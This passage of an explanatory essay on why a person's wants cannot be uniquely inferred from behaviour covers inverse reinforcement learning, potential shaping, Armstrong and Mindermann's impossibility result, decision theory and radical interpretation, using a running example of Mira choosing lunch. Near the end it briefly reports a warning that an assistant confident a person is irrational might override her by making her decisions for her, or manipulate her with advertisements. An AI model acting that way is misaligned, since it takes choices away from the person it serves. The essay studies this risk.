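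|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street: walks on | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Street: joins the queue | −0.8 | 10 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Queue: buys a pastry | 3 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Queue: gives up | 0 | 9 | −3 | 6 |

We can check the second row using the value of being in the queue, which is 12 under the first function and 9 under the second. Joining is then worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 12 = 10 under the first and 1.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 10 under the second.

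The first function describes a woman who dislikes queueing and loves pastries. The second describes one who enjoys queueing and gets nothing from the pastry, but hates to leave without one. Under both, joining is worth 1 more than walking on, and buying is worth 3 more than giving up. Both women therefore join 73 per cent of the time and, once in the queue, buy 95 per cent of the time, so nobody could tell them apart by watching this bakery.

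Andrew Ng and colleagues described the general recipe in 1999 and called it potential shaping. Give each state any number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

r′ = r + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, the street has a potential of 0 and the queue has a potential of 3. Joining gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and both ways of leaving the queue lose 3. To see why behaviour never changes, add up the discounted changes along any path:

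[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. Everything Mira could do from her present state thus changes in value by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The differences between actions stay the same, and so do her choices. Conversely, if each reward depends only on the state and the action, any other reward function that produces the same differences must be a shaped version of the first. Φ(s) is then the amount by which the value of state s has dropped, and these potentials are the missing numbers, one for each state.

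*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this is a property of the model, so no better estimation method can remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards also remain undetermined in states that the person's behaviour has zero probability of reaching.

Economists usually supply the missing numbers by assumption. In each state they choose one action, such as doing nothing, and treat its reward as known. If a researcher sets the rewards for walking on and giving up to 0, only the first function in the table remains possible. But if Mira is the second woman, the researcher will wrongly conclude that she loves pastries, and the model will still predict her behaviour at this bakery perfectly. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is far from harmless. They describe a more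 plausible use of it in a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, where the researchers set the reward for permanently stopping reading to 0.

### A reward function that fits any behaviour

An observer can produce a perfect fit without learning anything about what a person wants, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability:

r(s, a) = ln P(a | s)

In both the corrected maximum entropy method and the economists' model with a scale of 1, the value of a state is V = ln[sum of exp(Q)]. Suppose the reward for each action is the log of its probability, r = ln P, and V is 0 everywhere. There is then no future value to add, so Q = r and exp(Q) = P. The probabilities add up to 1, and ln 1 = 0, so V is indeed 0. The choice formula then returns the original probabilities. The proof doesn't depend on what the behaviour was, so a careful planner and someone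 acting without thought each get a reward function that explains them perfectly. At the fork, Mira's rewards would be ln 0.8 = −0.22 for the bakery and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for the salad bar.

This also works for the Boltzmann-rational Mira in the queue, whose values are calculated assuming the best possible future, if we subtract from each logarithm the largest one in the same state. Joining and buying then have a reward of 0, walking on has −1 and giving up has −3, so someone with these rewards wants only to do what she usually does. This reward function is also a shaped version of the first function in the table, with potentials equal to the values of the two states, 10 and 12.

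Such a reward function is still useful, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. From a given starting point, shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between any two policies stays the same. Starting from the street, always joining and buying is worth 10 under the first function and always walking on is worth 0. Under the logarithmic function they are worth 0 and −10, which is also a difference of 10. An assistant that only advises Mira at this bakery can therefore work out how much she would gain from a different habit without knowing why. It could also predict what she would do if one of her options disappeared. But van der Laan and colleagues stress that these comparisons generally hold only if the transition probabilities and discount factor stay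 the same.

Suppose the bakery closes for good, but people can still stand outside it. Joining the queue now just puts Mira back on the street. The first function gives joining a reward of −0.8, so she should walk on. The logarithmic function gives joining a reward of 0 and walking on a reward of −1, so an assistant that relied on it would send her to queue outside the closed shop every time.

### What each kind of behaviour settles

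In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much can be inferred about rewards from the behaviour of three kinds of agent: perfect maximisers, Boltzmann-rational agents and agents who follow the corrected maximum entropy model. They let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state s and the action a, which reveals a second source of ambiguity.

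An agent who can't control where an action leads can only judge the action by its average reward. Suppose the bakery's bread is fresh on half of all days, and Mira finds out whether it's fresh only when she gets there. If fresh bread is worth 4 to her and stale bread 0, a visit is worth 2 on average. If she has the opposite tastes, a visit is still worth 2 on average. Skalse and Abate use the term S′-redistribution for a change like this, which moves reward between the possible next states but keeps the average the same.

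Their theorem for Boltzmann-rational agents says that R₁ and R₂ lead to the same policy if and only if

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + e(s, a, s′)

where Φ is any potential, and e is any redistribution, meaning that its average over the next states is zero:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) × e(s, a, s′) = 0

The same holds for the maximum entropy model. Skalse and Abate also prove that two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Together, the two theorems imply that if Mira is Boltzmann-rational, unlimited data from one environment are enough to rank every policy in that environment correctly.

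A perfect maximiser discloses less. R₂ fits her behaviour as well as R₁ whenever there are numbers ψ(s), one for each state, such that

Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that are best under R₁. In other words, an observer can give each state any value at all, provided that the best actions achieve it and all the others fall short. How far they fall short is completely open.

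Suppose Mira chooses between pastry, salad and soup, never makes a mistake, and always has pastry. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 explain this, and so do rewards of 2, 0 and 1. An assistant could copy her perfectly, but if the bakery were shut it wouldn't know whether to order salad or soup. If she were Boltzmann-rational, she would sometimes choose salad or soup, and would more often choose the one she liked better. Skalse and Abate prove that perfect behaviour leaves some rankings undetermined in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. Perfect behaviour may not even reveal all the best actions. If two lunches are equally good and Mira always picks the same one out of habit, her choices can't show that the other is just as good.

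### Taking the reward function somewhere else

Engineers often want a reward function because they expect conditions to change. If they didn't, they could copy the behaviour instead. To say how badly a learned reward function might fail in a new environment, Skalse and Abate need a measure of how different two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other is a poor measure, because multiplying a function by a hundred can change its values greatly without changing the wants it expresses. Subtraction would also treat a tiny reward for pastry and a tiny penalty for it as nearly the same, although they express opposite wants.

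Their measure is the STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison". It applies to one environment, with given transition probabilities and a given discount factor. The version they use as standard has three steps:

1. Among all the functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared rewards).
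2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero everywhere. This removes the scale.
3. Do the same to the other function, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

If Mira faces the same choice among the three lunches every day, shaping can only add the same number to all three rewards, so the first step subtracts their average. Rewards of (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, −1), and rewards of (1, 2, 0) become (0, 1, −1). Both have length √2. Dividing each by its length leaves them 1 apart, and halving that gives a distance of 0.5. The distance from (2, 1, 0) to (20, 10, 0) is 0, because the two differ only in scale. The distance from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2) is 1, the maximum, because the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

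The measure is useful because it bounds how much someone can lose by acting on the wrong function. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. It is never more than a fixed multiple of the distance, and for some choices it is at least another fixed multiple of the distance.

Skalse and Abate then consider all the reward functions that perfectly explain an agent's behaviour in one environment, and measure the distances between them in another. If the transition probabilities differ, even in one state, the greatest distance is 1. The same is true if the discount factor differs, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. This applies to all three kinds of agent and to any behaviour they might show, so there are always two reward functions that explain the data perfectly but favour opposite or almost opposite behaviour in the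 new environment.

One might expect a slight change to do only slight damage. It needn't, because the adjustments that cancel out in the old environment can be as large as one likes. Let fresh bread be worth M to Mira and stale bread 4 − M. While half the days have fresh bread, a visit to the bakery is worth 2 whatever M is. If the share of fresh days rises to 51 per cent, a visit is worth

0.51 × M + 0.49 × (4 − M) = 1.96 + 0.02 × M

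If M is really 4, a visit is worth 2.04. But M = −100 fits the old data just as well, and makes a visit worth −0.04. A salad is worth 1, so it is the worse lunch if M is 4 and the better one if M is −100.

The discount factor causes the same trouble. A designer might decide that Mira is too impatient, and have the assistant plan with a discount factor of 0.91 instead of her 0.9. Using the first reward function, shaped by a potential of Φ for the queue, a trip to join the queue and buy a pastry is worth

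0.91 × 3 − 0.8 + (0.9 − 0.91) × Φ = 1.93 − 0.01 × Φ

The trip is clearly worthwhile if the potential is 0. A potential of 200 fits everything she has ever done, but it makes the trip worth −0.07, so the assistant will advise her never to join.

These are worst cases. With a potential of 200, Mira would get 179.2 from joining a queue and lose 197 by buying the pastry, and few observers would consider such a person plausible. Skalse and Abate show that ruling out enough candidates in advance can avoid some of the negative results. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, no two candidates differ by potential shaping. But the restriction has to be true of the person, and an observer can't confirm that from her behaviour in the old environment.

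Rawat and Rust describe a case in which a restriction of this kind helped. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained by an earlier imitation method failed completely. The ant developed a new crawling gait when given a reward function learned by their own method, which separates the reward from a potential. Their proof that the method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires that the outcome of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on the state. A reward based on a robot's speed or position may meet the second condition, but Mira's wants may not, because she may care how she gets her lunch as well as what it is.

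### When beliefs are unknown too

So far the observer has known what Mira expects to happen. Go back to the fork, where she chooses the bakery 80 per cent of the time and β is 1. Suppose she goes there for fresh bread, and that she values anything else the bakery sells exactly as much as a salad, which counts as 0. If p is the probability she gives to finding fresh bread, and u is what it is worth to her, her choices show only that

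p × u = ln 4 = 1.39

| Chance she gives to fresh bread | What fresh bread is worth to her | How often she would go if she knew it was certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 2.77 | 94% |
| 1/4 | 5.55 | 99.6% |

The rows describe the same behaviour today, but the last column shows that they differ in what would happen if the assistant told her that the bread was always fresh. They also differ in how disappointed she would be without it.

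The problem is worse when choices have later consequences, because for every belief an observer might attribute to her, some reward function makes the fit perfect. Start from the values Q and V that explain her behaviour, choose any transition probabilities p′ for her to believe in, and set

r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ p′(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

By construction, someone with these beliefs and rewards has the same Q as before and so acts the same way. In the queue example, an observer who thinks Mira is certain of her place in the queue will infer a reward of −0.8 for joining and conclude that she dislikes queueing. An observer who thinks she expects the baker to turn her away half the time will infer a reward of 10 − 0.9 × (½ × 12 + ½ × 10) = 0.1 and conclude that she slightly enjoys it.

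Economists who assume rational expectations avoid this problem, because they can estimate the transition probabilities from records of what actually happened. Economists can also infer beliefs from behaviour when they are confident about the wants. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players, which assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With this assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Choosing lunch has no comparable score that researchers could use to fix the wants.

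### Probability and utility in decision theory

Decision theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to derive both beliefs and wants from preferences. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to resolve it. He considered a person who can rank all possible acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. If her rankings satisfy certain axioms, she ranks the acts by expected utility, with a single probability for each event and a utility for each outcome that is unique up to scale and an added constant. Her probabilities are inferred from choices that resemble bets. If Mira prefers a pastry voucher that is valid only if it rains to one that is valid only if it stays dry, she must think rain is more likely.

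That conclusion depends on the pastry being worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. If it isn't, she has what decision theorists call a state-dependent utility. Suppose the first voucher is worth exactly twice as much to her as the second. She may think that rain has a probability of 2/3 and enjoy pastries equally in any weather. Or she may think that rain has a probability of 1/2 and enjoy pastries twice as much when it rains. In general, if p(s) is her probability for state s and u(x, s) is the utility of outcome x in that state, then

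p(s) × u(x, s) = q(s) × [p(s) ÷ q(s) × u(x, s)]

for any other probabilities q that are positive in the same states. Replacing p by q and u by the expression in brackets leaves every expected utility unchanged, so no ranking of acts could show which pair is hers. Savage's probabilities are unique only because his theorem looks for utilities that don't vary with the state.

The economist Robert Aumann put this objection to Savage in a letter in 1971. His example was a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man may prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks it no more likely than her death, because money would mean little to him without her. One reply is to treat "money while she is alive" and "money after her death" as different outcomes. But then the same outcome can no longer occur both if she lives and if she dies, so we can't measure his beliefs by comparing bets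 on each for the same prize.

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, does without the division into states and outcomes. A person gives each proposition both a probability P and a desirability V, which is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. Here even the form of the theory leaves the probabilities open. Set the scale so that a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0. Then for any number c that keeps 1 + c × V(X) positive for every proposition X, the following pair produces exactly the same preferences:

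P′(X) = P(X) × [1 + c × V(X)]

V′(X) = V(X) ÷ [1 + c × V(X)]

For example, Mira may give fresh bread a probability of 1/2, with a desirability of 1 if there is some and −1 if there isn't. Setting c = 1/2 changes the probability to 3/4 and the desirabilities to 2/3 and −2. Mira would then think fresh bread more likely than not, but her preferences between propositions would all stay the same. Multiplying the two formulas shows that P × V is also unchanged, just as p × u was at the fork. Her preferences would settle the probabilities only if desirabilities had no limit in either direction, which is hard to believe when the choice is about lunch. To learn what Mira believes as well as what she wants, an observer therefore needs something besides her preferences, such as her own estimate of how often the bread is fresh.

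## When the way of deciding is unknown too

So far the assistant has assumed that Mira's planner is Boltzmann-rational, so that she goes more often to the lunch she values more. Her ten lunches don't establish this. If the assistant has to infer her planner as well as her wants, no amount of watching her can rule out any want.

A minus sign is enough to show the problem. Suppose β is −1 instead of 1. Mira then chooses worse options more often, and the calculation at the fork gives

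Q(bakery) − Q(salad bar) = ln 4 ÷ (−1) = −1.39

This Mira dislikes the bakery but chooses badly, so she goes there 80 per cent of the time, just as often as the Mira with β = 1 who likes it. An assistant that thinks Mira is competent should order her pastries, and one that thinks she is perverse should order her salads. Watching her choose from new menus at new prices wouldn't show which assistant is right, because whatever makes a pastry worth 1 more to the competent Mira can make it worth 1 less to the perverse one, and the two would still behave alike.

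### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this a general result. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. The pair is compatible with a policy π if p turns R into π, written p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, including situations she will never meet. The observer therefore has nothing more to learn from watching her, and only has to divide her policy into a planner and a reward function.

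Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner p that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Someone could therefore claim that Mira most wants to stand in a fountain at noon. Her lunches are consistent with this if her planner sends her to the bakery four days out of five whatever she wants.

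In the previous section, watching a person in more environments could at least reduce the ambiguity. It doesn't help here, because a planner can include a response to every environment. Nor does Bayes's rule. To find how probable a policy is under a given reward function, an observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum needs a prior P(p) over ways of deciding, and behaviour doesn't supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that you can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

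### What ignorance can cost

If the assistant acts anyway, its regret is the value it could have achieved under the person's true reward function minus the value it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy, there is a reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

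This again follows from changing the sign of the reward function. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward function under which the best and worst policies differ in value by M. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best by M/2 or more under R, the theorem holds. Otherwise, it beats the worst by more than M/2. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the assistant's policy falls short of it by more than M/2.

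For a single lunch with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always orders pastry reaches this maximum if Mira hates pastry and loves salad. If it tosses a coin instead, its average regret is 1 whether she loves pastry and hates salad or the reverse. Favouring either lunch would raise the average regret if she loves the other. Tossing a coin therefore minimises the worst-case average regret for an assistant that has ruled nothing out, although it ignores everything Mira has done.

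### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

A planner that ignores all wants looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They show that some absurd pairs of planner and wants are very simple. Their theorems are for policies without randomness, so to apply them to Mira we can count the date as part of the state and say that she goes to the bakery on eight particular days and to the salad bar on the other two.

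| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and goes through the motions |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | All she wants is to do what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and does it for that reason |

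All three pairs reproduce her lunches perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, and argue in three steps that they are nearly as short as any compatible pair:

1. Take the shortest compatible pair, whatever it may be. A program that outputs the pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output π. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the pair.
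2. Given π, a few more instructions produce any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner they amount to "follow π, and set all rewards to zero".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair.

If the shortest pair took a million bits and the extra instructions took 200, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,200.

The same reasoning covers the perverse Mira. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that negates the reward function before applying p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), which is π. In a program, this means changing the sign of every reward and having the planner minimise the total instead of maximising it. So if (p, R) is a sensible account of Mira, then (−p, −R), which gives her exactly the opposite wants, is about equally simple.

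Simplicity favours the absurd pairs over the sensible one only if the sensible pair is a good deal longer than they are, which nothing so far has shown. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They argue informally because by "sensible" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, which nobody can write down precisely.

A sensible pair has to describe human biases in detail, including anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The pair must specify how strong anchoring is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. From a sensible pair, one could calculate how far a person falls short of her own wants in every situation, which is a very complicated function. The shortfall is always zero for the indifferent and greedy planners, and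 it is the same at every step for the anti-greedy planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, since people interpret the same behaviour differently. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, but haven't found one.

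### Does the argument hold up?

Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Mira is the single character "0" and all other accounts are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few operations in their proof have short programs. That seems fair, since anyone designing such a language would already have to know the right answer.

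The size of this constant matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it. In the reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) published by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one of the three reviewers asked for an upper limit on the constant, but the final version doesn't give one. The proof therefore leaves open whether a strict simplicity prior would give the competent Mira and the perverse one similar probabilities or heavily favour one of them. But "find the largest" and "find the smallest" are equally short instructions in most languages, and nobody has given a reason to expect any difference in length to favour the right explanation.

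The same reviewer thought the regret bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and saw the result about simplicity as the real contribution. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any humans, and pointed out that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward. Both points are correct, but good performance here usually means doing a task about as well as a competent demonstrator. The impossibility result matters when a machine is supposed to do better than the person it learns from.

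The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human biases are complicated, but so is the human policy, and the conjecture depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than it needs to be to produce that policy. Perhaps the shortest program that behaves like Mira works by representing what she wants and how she decides. In that case the sensible pair is the shortest, and each degenerate pair is slightly longer because its copy of π contains the sensible pair. The argument might also prove too much. By the same reasoning, one could "explain" the history of the universe with no starting conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

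The best answer is that a sensible pair has to identify which behaviour is a mistake, which isn't necessary for prediction. Suppose Mira avoids the bakery after a bad review and also after a bad horoscope. A program can predict both regularities in her policy without classifying either, but a sensible pair has to count her response to the horoscope as a mistake. If her brain marks the difference in some simple way, the classification adds little length and the conjecture may be false. If not, the classification is extra information, and a preference for short programs will favour pairs that omit it.

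Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, given some assumptions about how planners read reward functions. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent planner, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Rohin Shah, who republished an early version of the argument, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and considered it only suggestive about the complexity penalties that machine-learning engineers use.

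### Looking inside the head

A policy describes only what a person does. Brains offer further evidence, because two programs can behave identically and still work differently inside. Engineers call knowledge of behaviour "black-box" and knowledge of the mechanism "white-box".

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which white-box knowledge helps. Alice has three kings and two tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, so they will compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his manner that he has the four tens. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read the program in her head, we could tell which explanation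 is right. If she wants money, the program would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call when they are above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it would estimate them from his behaviour and call when they are below one half.

This works only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Programmers write such labels, and neurons come without them. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that shows how much can remain open even when we know the entire mechanism. The machine presses button A over and over. Whenever someone else presses button X, it switches from A to B, or back again. That is its whole program, and at least three accounts of its wants are plausible:

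- It wants A pressed, and pressing X is like coercive brain surgery.
- It wants B pressed, and pressing X frees it from an annoying obligation.
- It always does what it wants, and pressing X changes which button it enjoys.

A critic who writes as Veedrac objected that this confuses a model with the thing modelled. A temperature scale can give hotter things larger numbers or smaller ones, and both scales are equally simple, but some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, Veedrac argued, a person really does like some things more than others, even if a reward function can represent that with either sign. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong replied that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we place on it, not a fact about the world. In his view, a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us.

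As Veedrac points out, if pain and pleasure are brain states that an observer could learn to recognise, then the perverse Mira, who suffers through every pastry, differs from the competent Mira however an observer interprets them. But the observer would learn only her experienced utility, which may not match what she wants, so someone would still have to decide how much her enjoyment counts.

### How people manage it

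People often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. If a man walks into a glass door, observers can easily tell that he didn't want to hit his head. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them.

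Armstrong thinks that evolution supplied them. People understand others partly by simulating them, and their goals evolved together with their expectations about how someone with such goals behaves. "She is angry" is therefore a simple explanation to a human, but a very complicated one to a system without the same machinery. Similarly, "Thor is angry" once seemed a natural explanation of lightning, though it is far more complicated than electromagnetism. Armstrong accepts that an AI system could predict people perfectly without this machinery, but warns that it might conclude that they are fully rational. The system would need the human way of dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes in order to serve people.

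Normative assumptions can be modest. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests a few, such as that regret is bad, or that what people say and what they do should mostly reflect the same wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that a person gets better over time at obtaining what she wants. Suppose Mira ate pastries for lunch for a month and then gradually changed to salads. An observer who thinks she is learning will conclude that she prefers salads, while one who thinks her judgement is getting worse will conclude that she prefers pastries. The observers can't tell from her lunches which of them is right.

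Some researchers avoid stating assumptions about how an agent decides by collecting behaviour from tasks in which they already know the reward. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a system on such examples to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Someone still has to supply the correct rewards for the training tasks, and the method assumes that people will behave the same way in new tasks.

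The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose an assistant shows Mira a manipulative advertisement and she begins to buy twice as many pastries. Depending on the assumptions, either the advertisement worked because she loves pastries, or her wants are unchanged and she now pursues them less well. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system counts as overriding someone's wants when it puts her in a situation where her own policy serves those wants very badly. They warn that if a system is confident that a person is irrational, the best way to satisfy her reward function may be to make her decisions for her. Their formal model does not represent her interest in making them herself.

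### Radical interpretation

The same problem arises in the philosophy of language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language nobody else knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the translator may write "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine held that no behaviour could decide between such translations and that there is nothing further to discover, so the word has no determinate reference.

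Quine's student Donald Davidson noticed that meanings and beliefs have to be inferred together. If a speaker says "gavagai" when there is no rabbit, she may mean something else by the word or she may be mistaken. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson compares this to decision theory, in which choices depend jointly on beliefs and wants. His solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and looks for an account that makes her, in Davidson's words, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards.

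Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed the question in its most general form. We know every physical fact about a man named Karl, down to the charge of each particle in his brain, and nothing else about him in particular. How do those facts fix what he believes, wants and means? Lewis lists six constraints on an acceptable answer, two of which bear directly on Mira:

- **Charity.** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his life so far. This allows for honest error. If he has had misleading evidence, the interpreter should attribute to him the mistakes that anyone would have made in his place.
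- **Rationalisation.** Karl's beliefs and wants give him good reasons for what he does, ideally by making each action the one with the highest expected utility.

Rationalisation and charity both count against the perverse Mira, whose wants give her no reason to visit the bakery. The greedy planner satisfies rationalisation perfectly, because this Mira wants nothing except to go to the bakery. Only charity rules out the greedy planner, because nobody we know wants just to do whatever they happen to do.

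Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy remains when no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, it would show "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He would presumably have taken Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem to show that simplicity and a good fit are not the only constraints, because common sense about people also helps to define what a want is. Lewis thinks there is a fact about what Mira wants, whereas Armstrong thinks there is only a useful way of describing her. Both would advise an engineer to build in the constraints that people use.

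It is doubtful that those constraints suffice. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine Lewis's hope that decision theory could largely determine what a person believes and wants. They argue that existing versions of the theory either leave several interpretations open, don't apply to ordinary people, or require information that the physical facts can't provide. For example, a preference for tea over coffee is a state of mind, so an interpreter can't read it off someone's movements. They also point out that a charitable interpretation depends on who is interpreting. Three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would arrive at three different accounts of the same woman. If an assistant had its designers' tastes, it would interpret Mira charitably by assuming that she shares them.

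Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way, by asking about Karl without considering others of his kind. An assistant has plenty of evidence about other people, so it can reasonably doubt that Mira hates everything she eats if almost nobody else does. But to know that almost nobody does, it must already have interpreted those other people, and the perverse reading fits all of them as well as it fits her.

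### Telling mistakes from preferences

Economists traditionally avoided the problem by relying on revealed preference, which treats whatever people choose as what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approximation often acceptable, but someone who fails to achieve a goal within reach didn't necessarily want to fail. Even when Rawat and Rust treat beliefs and the discount factor as unknown too, they take the rule by which people decide as given.

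In 2007 and 2008, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences, given some assumptions about what people could plausibly want. Bets are the clearest case. Suppose Mira pays 6 euros for a ticket that returns 10 euros if the bakery runs out of salads before noon. If she buys it to make money, she must think the chance of that is at least 60 per cent. According to the bakery's records, it is 10 per cent, so the ticket returns 1 euro on average. The obvious conclusion is that she overestimates how often the salads run out, and that this may be why she never goes there for one.

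We can reach it only by assuming that 10 euros are worth the same to her whether or not the salads run out, and that she doesn't enjoy losing money or buy tickets for the thrill. Hardly anyone would object to these assumptions for small bets about lunch. But the first is false for Aumann's husband, who bets on his wife's survival. The method works where people already agree about what is worth wanting, because it relies on that agreement to identify a mistake.

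In other cases there is no such agreement. If Mira plans every morning to have a salad but buys a pastry every noon, one economist may say that she lacks self-control and another that she likes making virtuous plans. Calling the morning preference the real one is a normative assumption, and it is more controversial than assuming that people prefer 10 euros to nothing.

### Christiano's easy problem

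In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that a machine meant to help people has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even though it leaves out all the practical difficulties of collecting and processing data.

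Ordinary machine learning improves a model by making it more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model of Mira would include her mistakes, and an assistant that acted on it would repeat them. To avoid this, the assistant needs a model of her errors to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". More data can't improve it in the usual way, because two error models can predict the same behaviour equally well and still lead to different advice.

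Christiano thinks that if science looked for what the brain is really trying to do, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values. Some psychologists explain biases as a sensible use of limited mental effort in the environment where humans evolved, and an observer could in principle use this explanation to predict people's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard to do and assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

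Christiano thinks machines can infer goals in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of error is about right. Driving from one place to another is one such domain, since a wrong turn is easy to recognise when the destination is known. Designing a city or running a company is not, because people disagree about what a good result would be, the consequences spread far beyond the original decision, and even a complete record of what the planners did would not show which choices they ought to regret.

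## When the assumed way of deciding is wrong

An assistant that has to order lunch today must assume a planner, a model of how Mira decides, before anyone has settled how she really does. No planner simple enough to compute with matches a real person exactly. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. Some mismatches are harmless, but others lead an observer to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

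### A present-biased Mira

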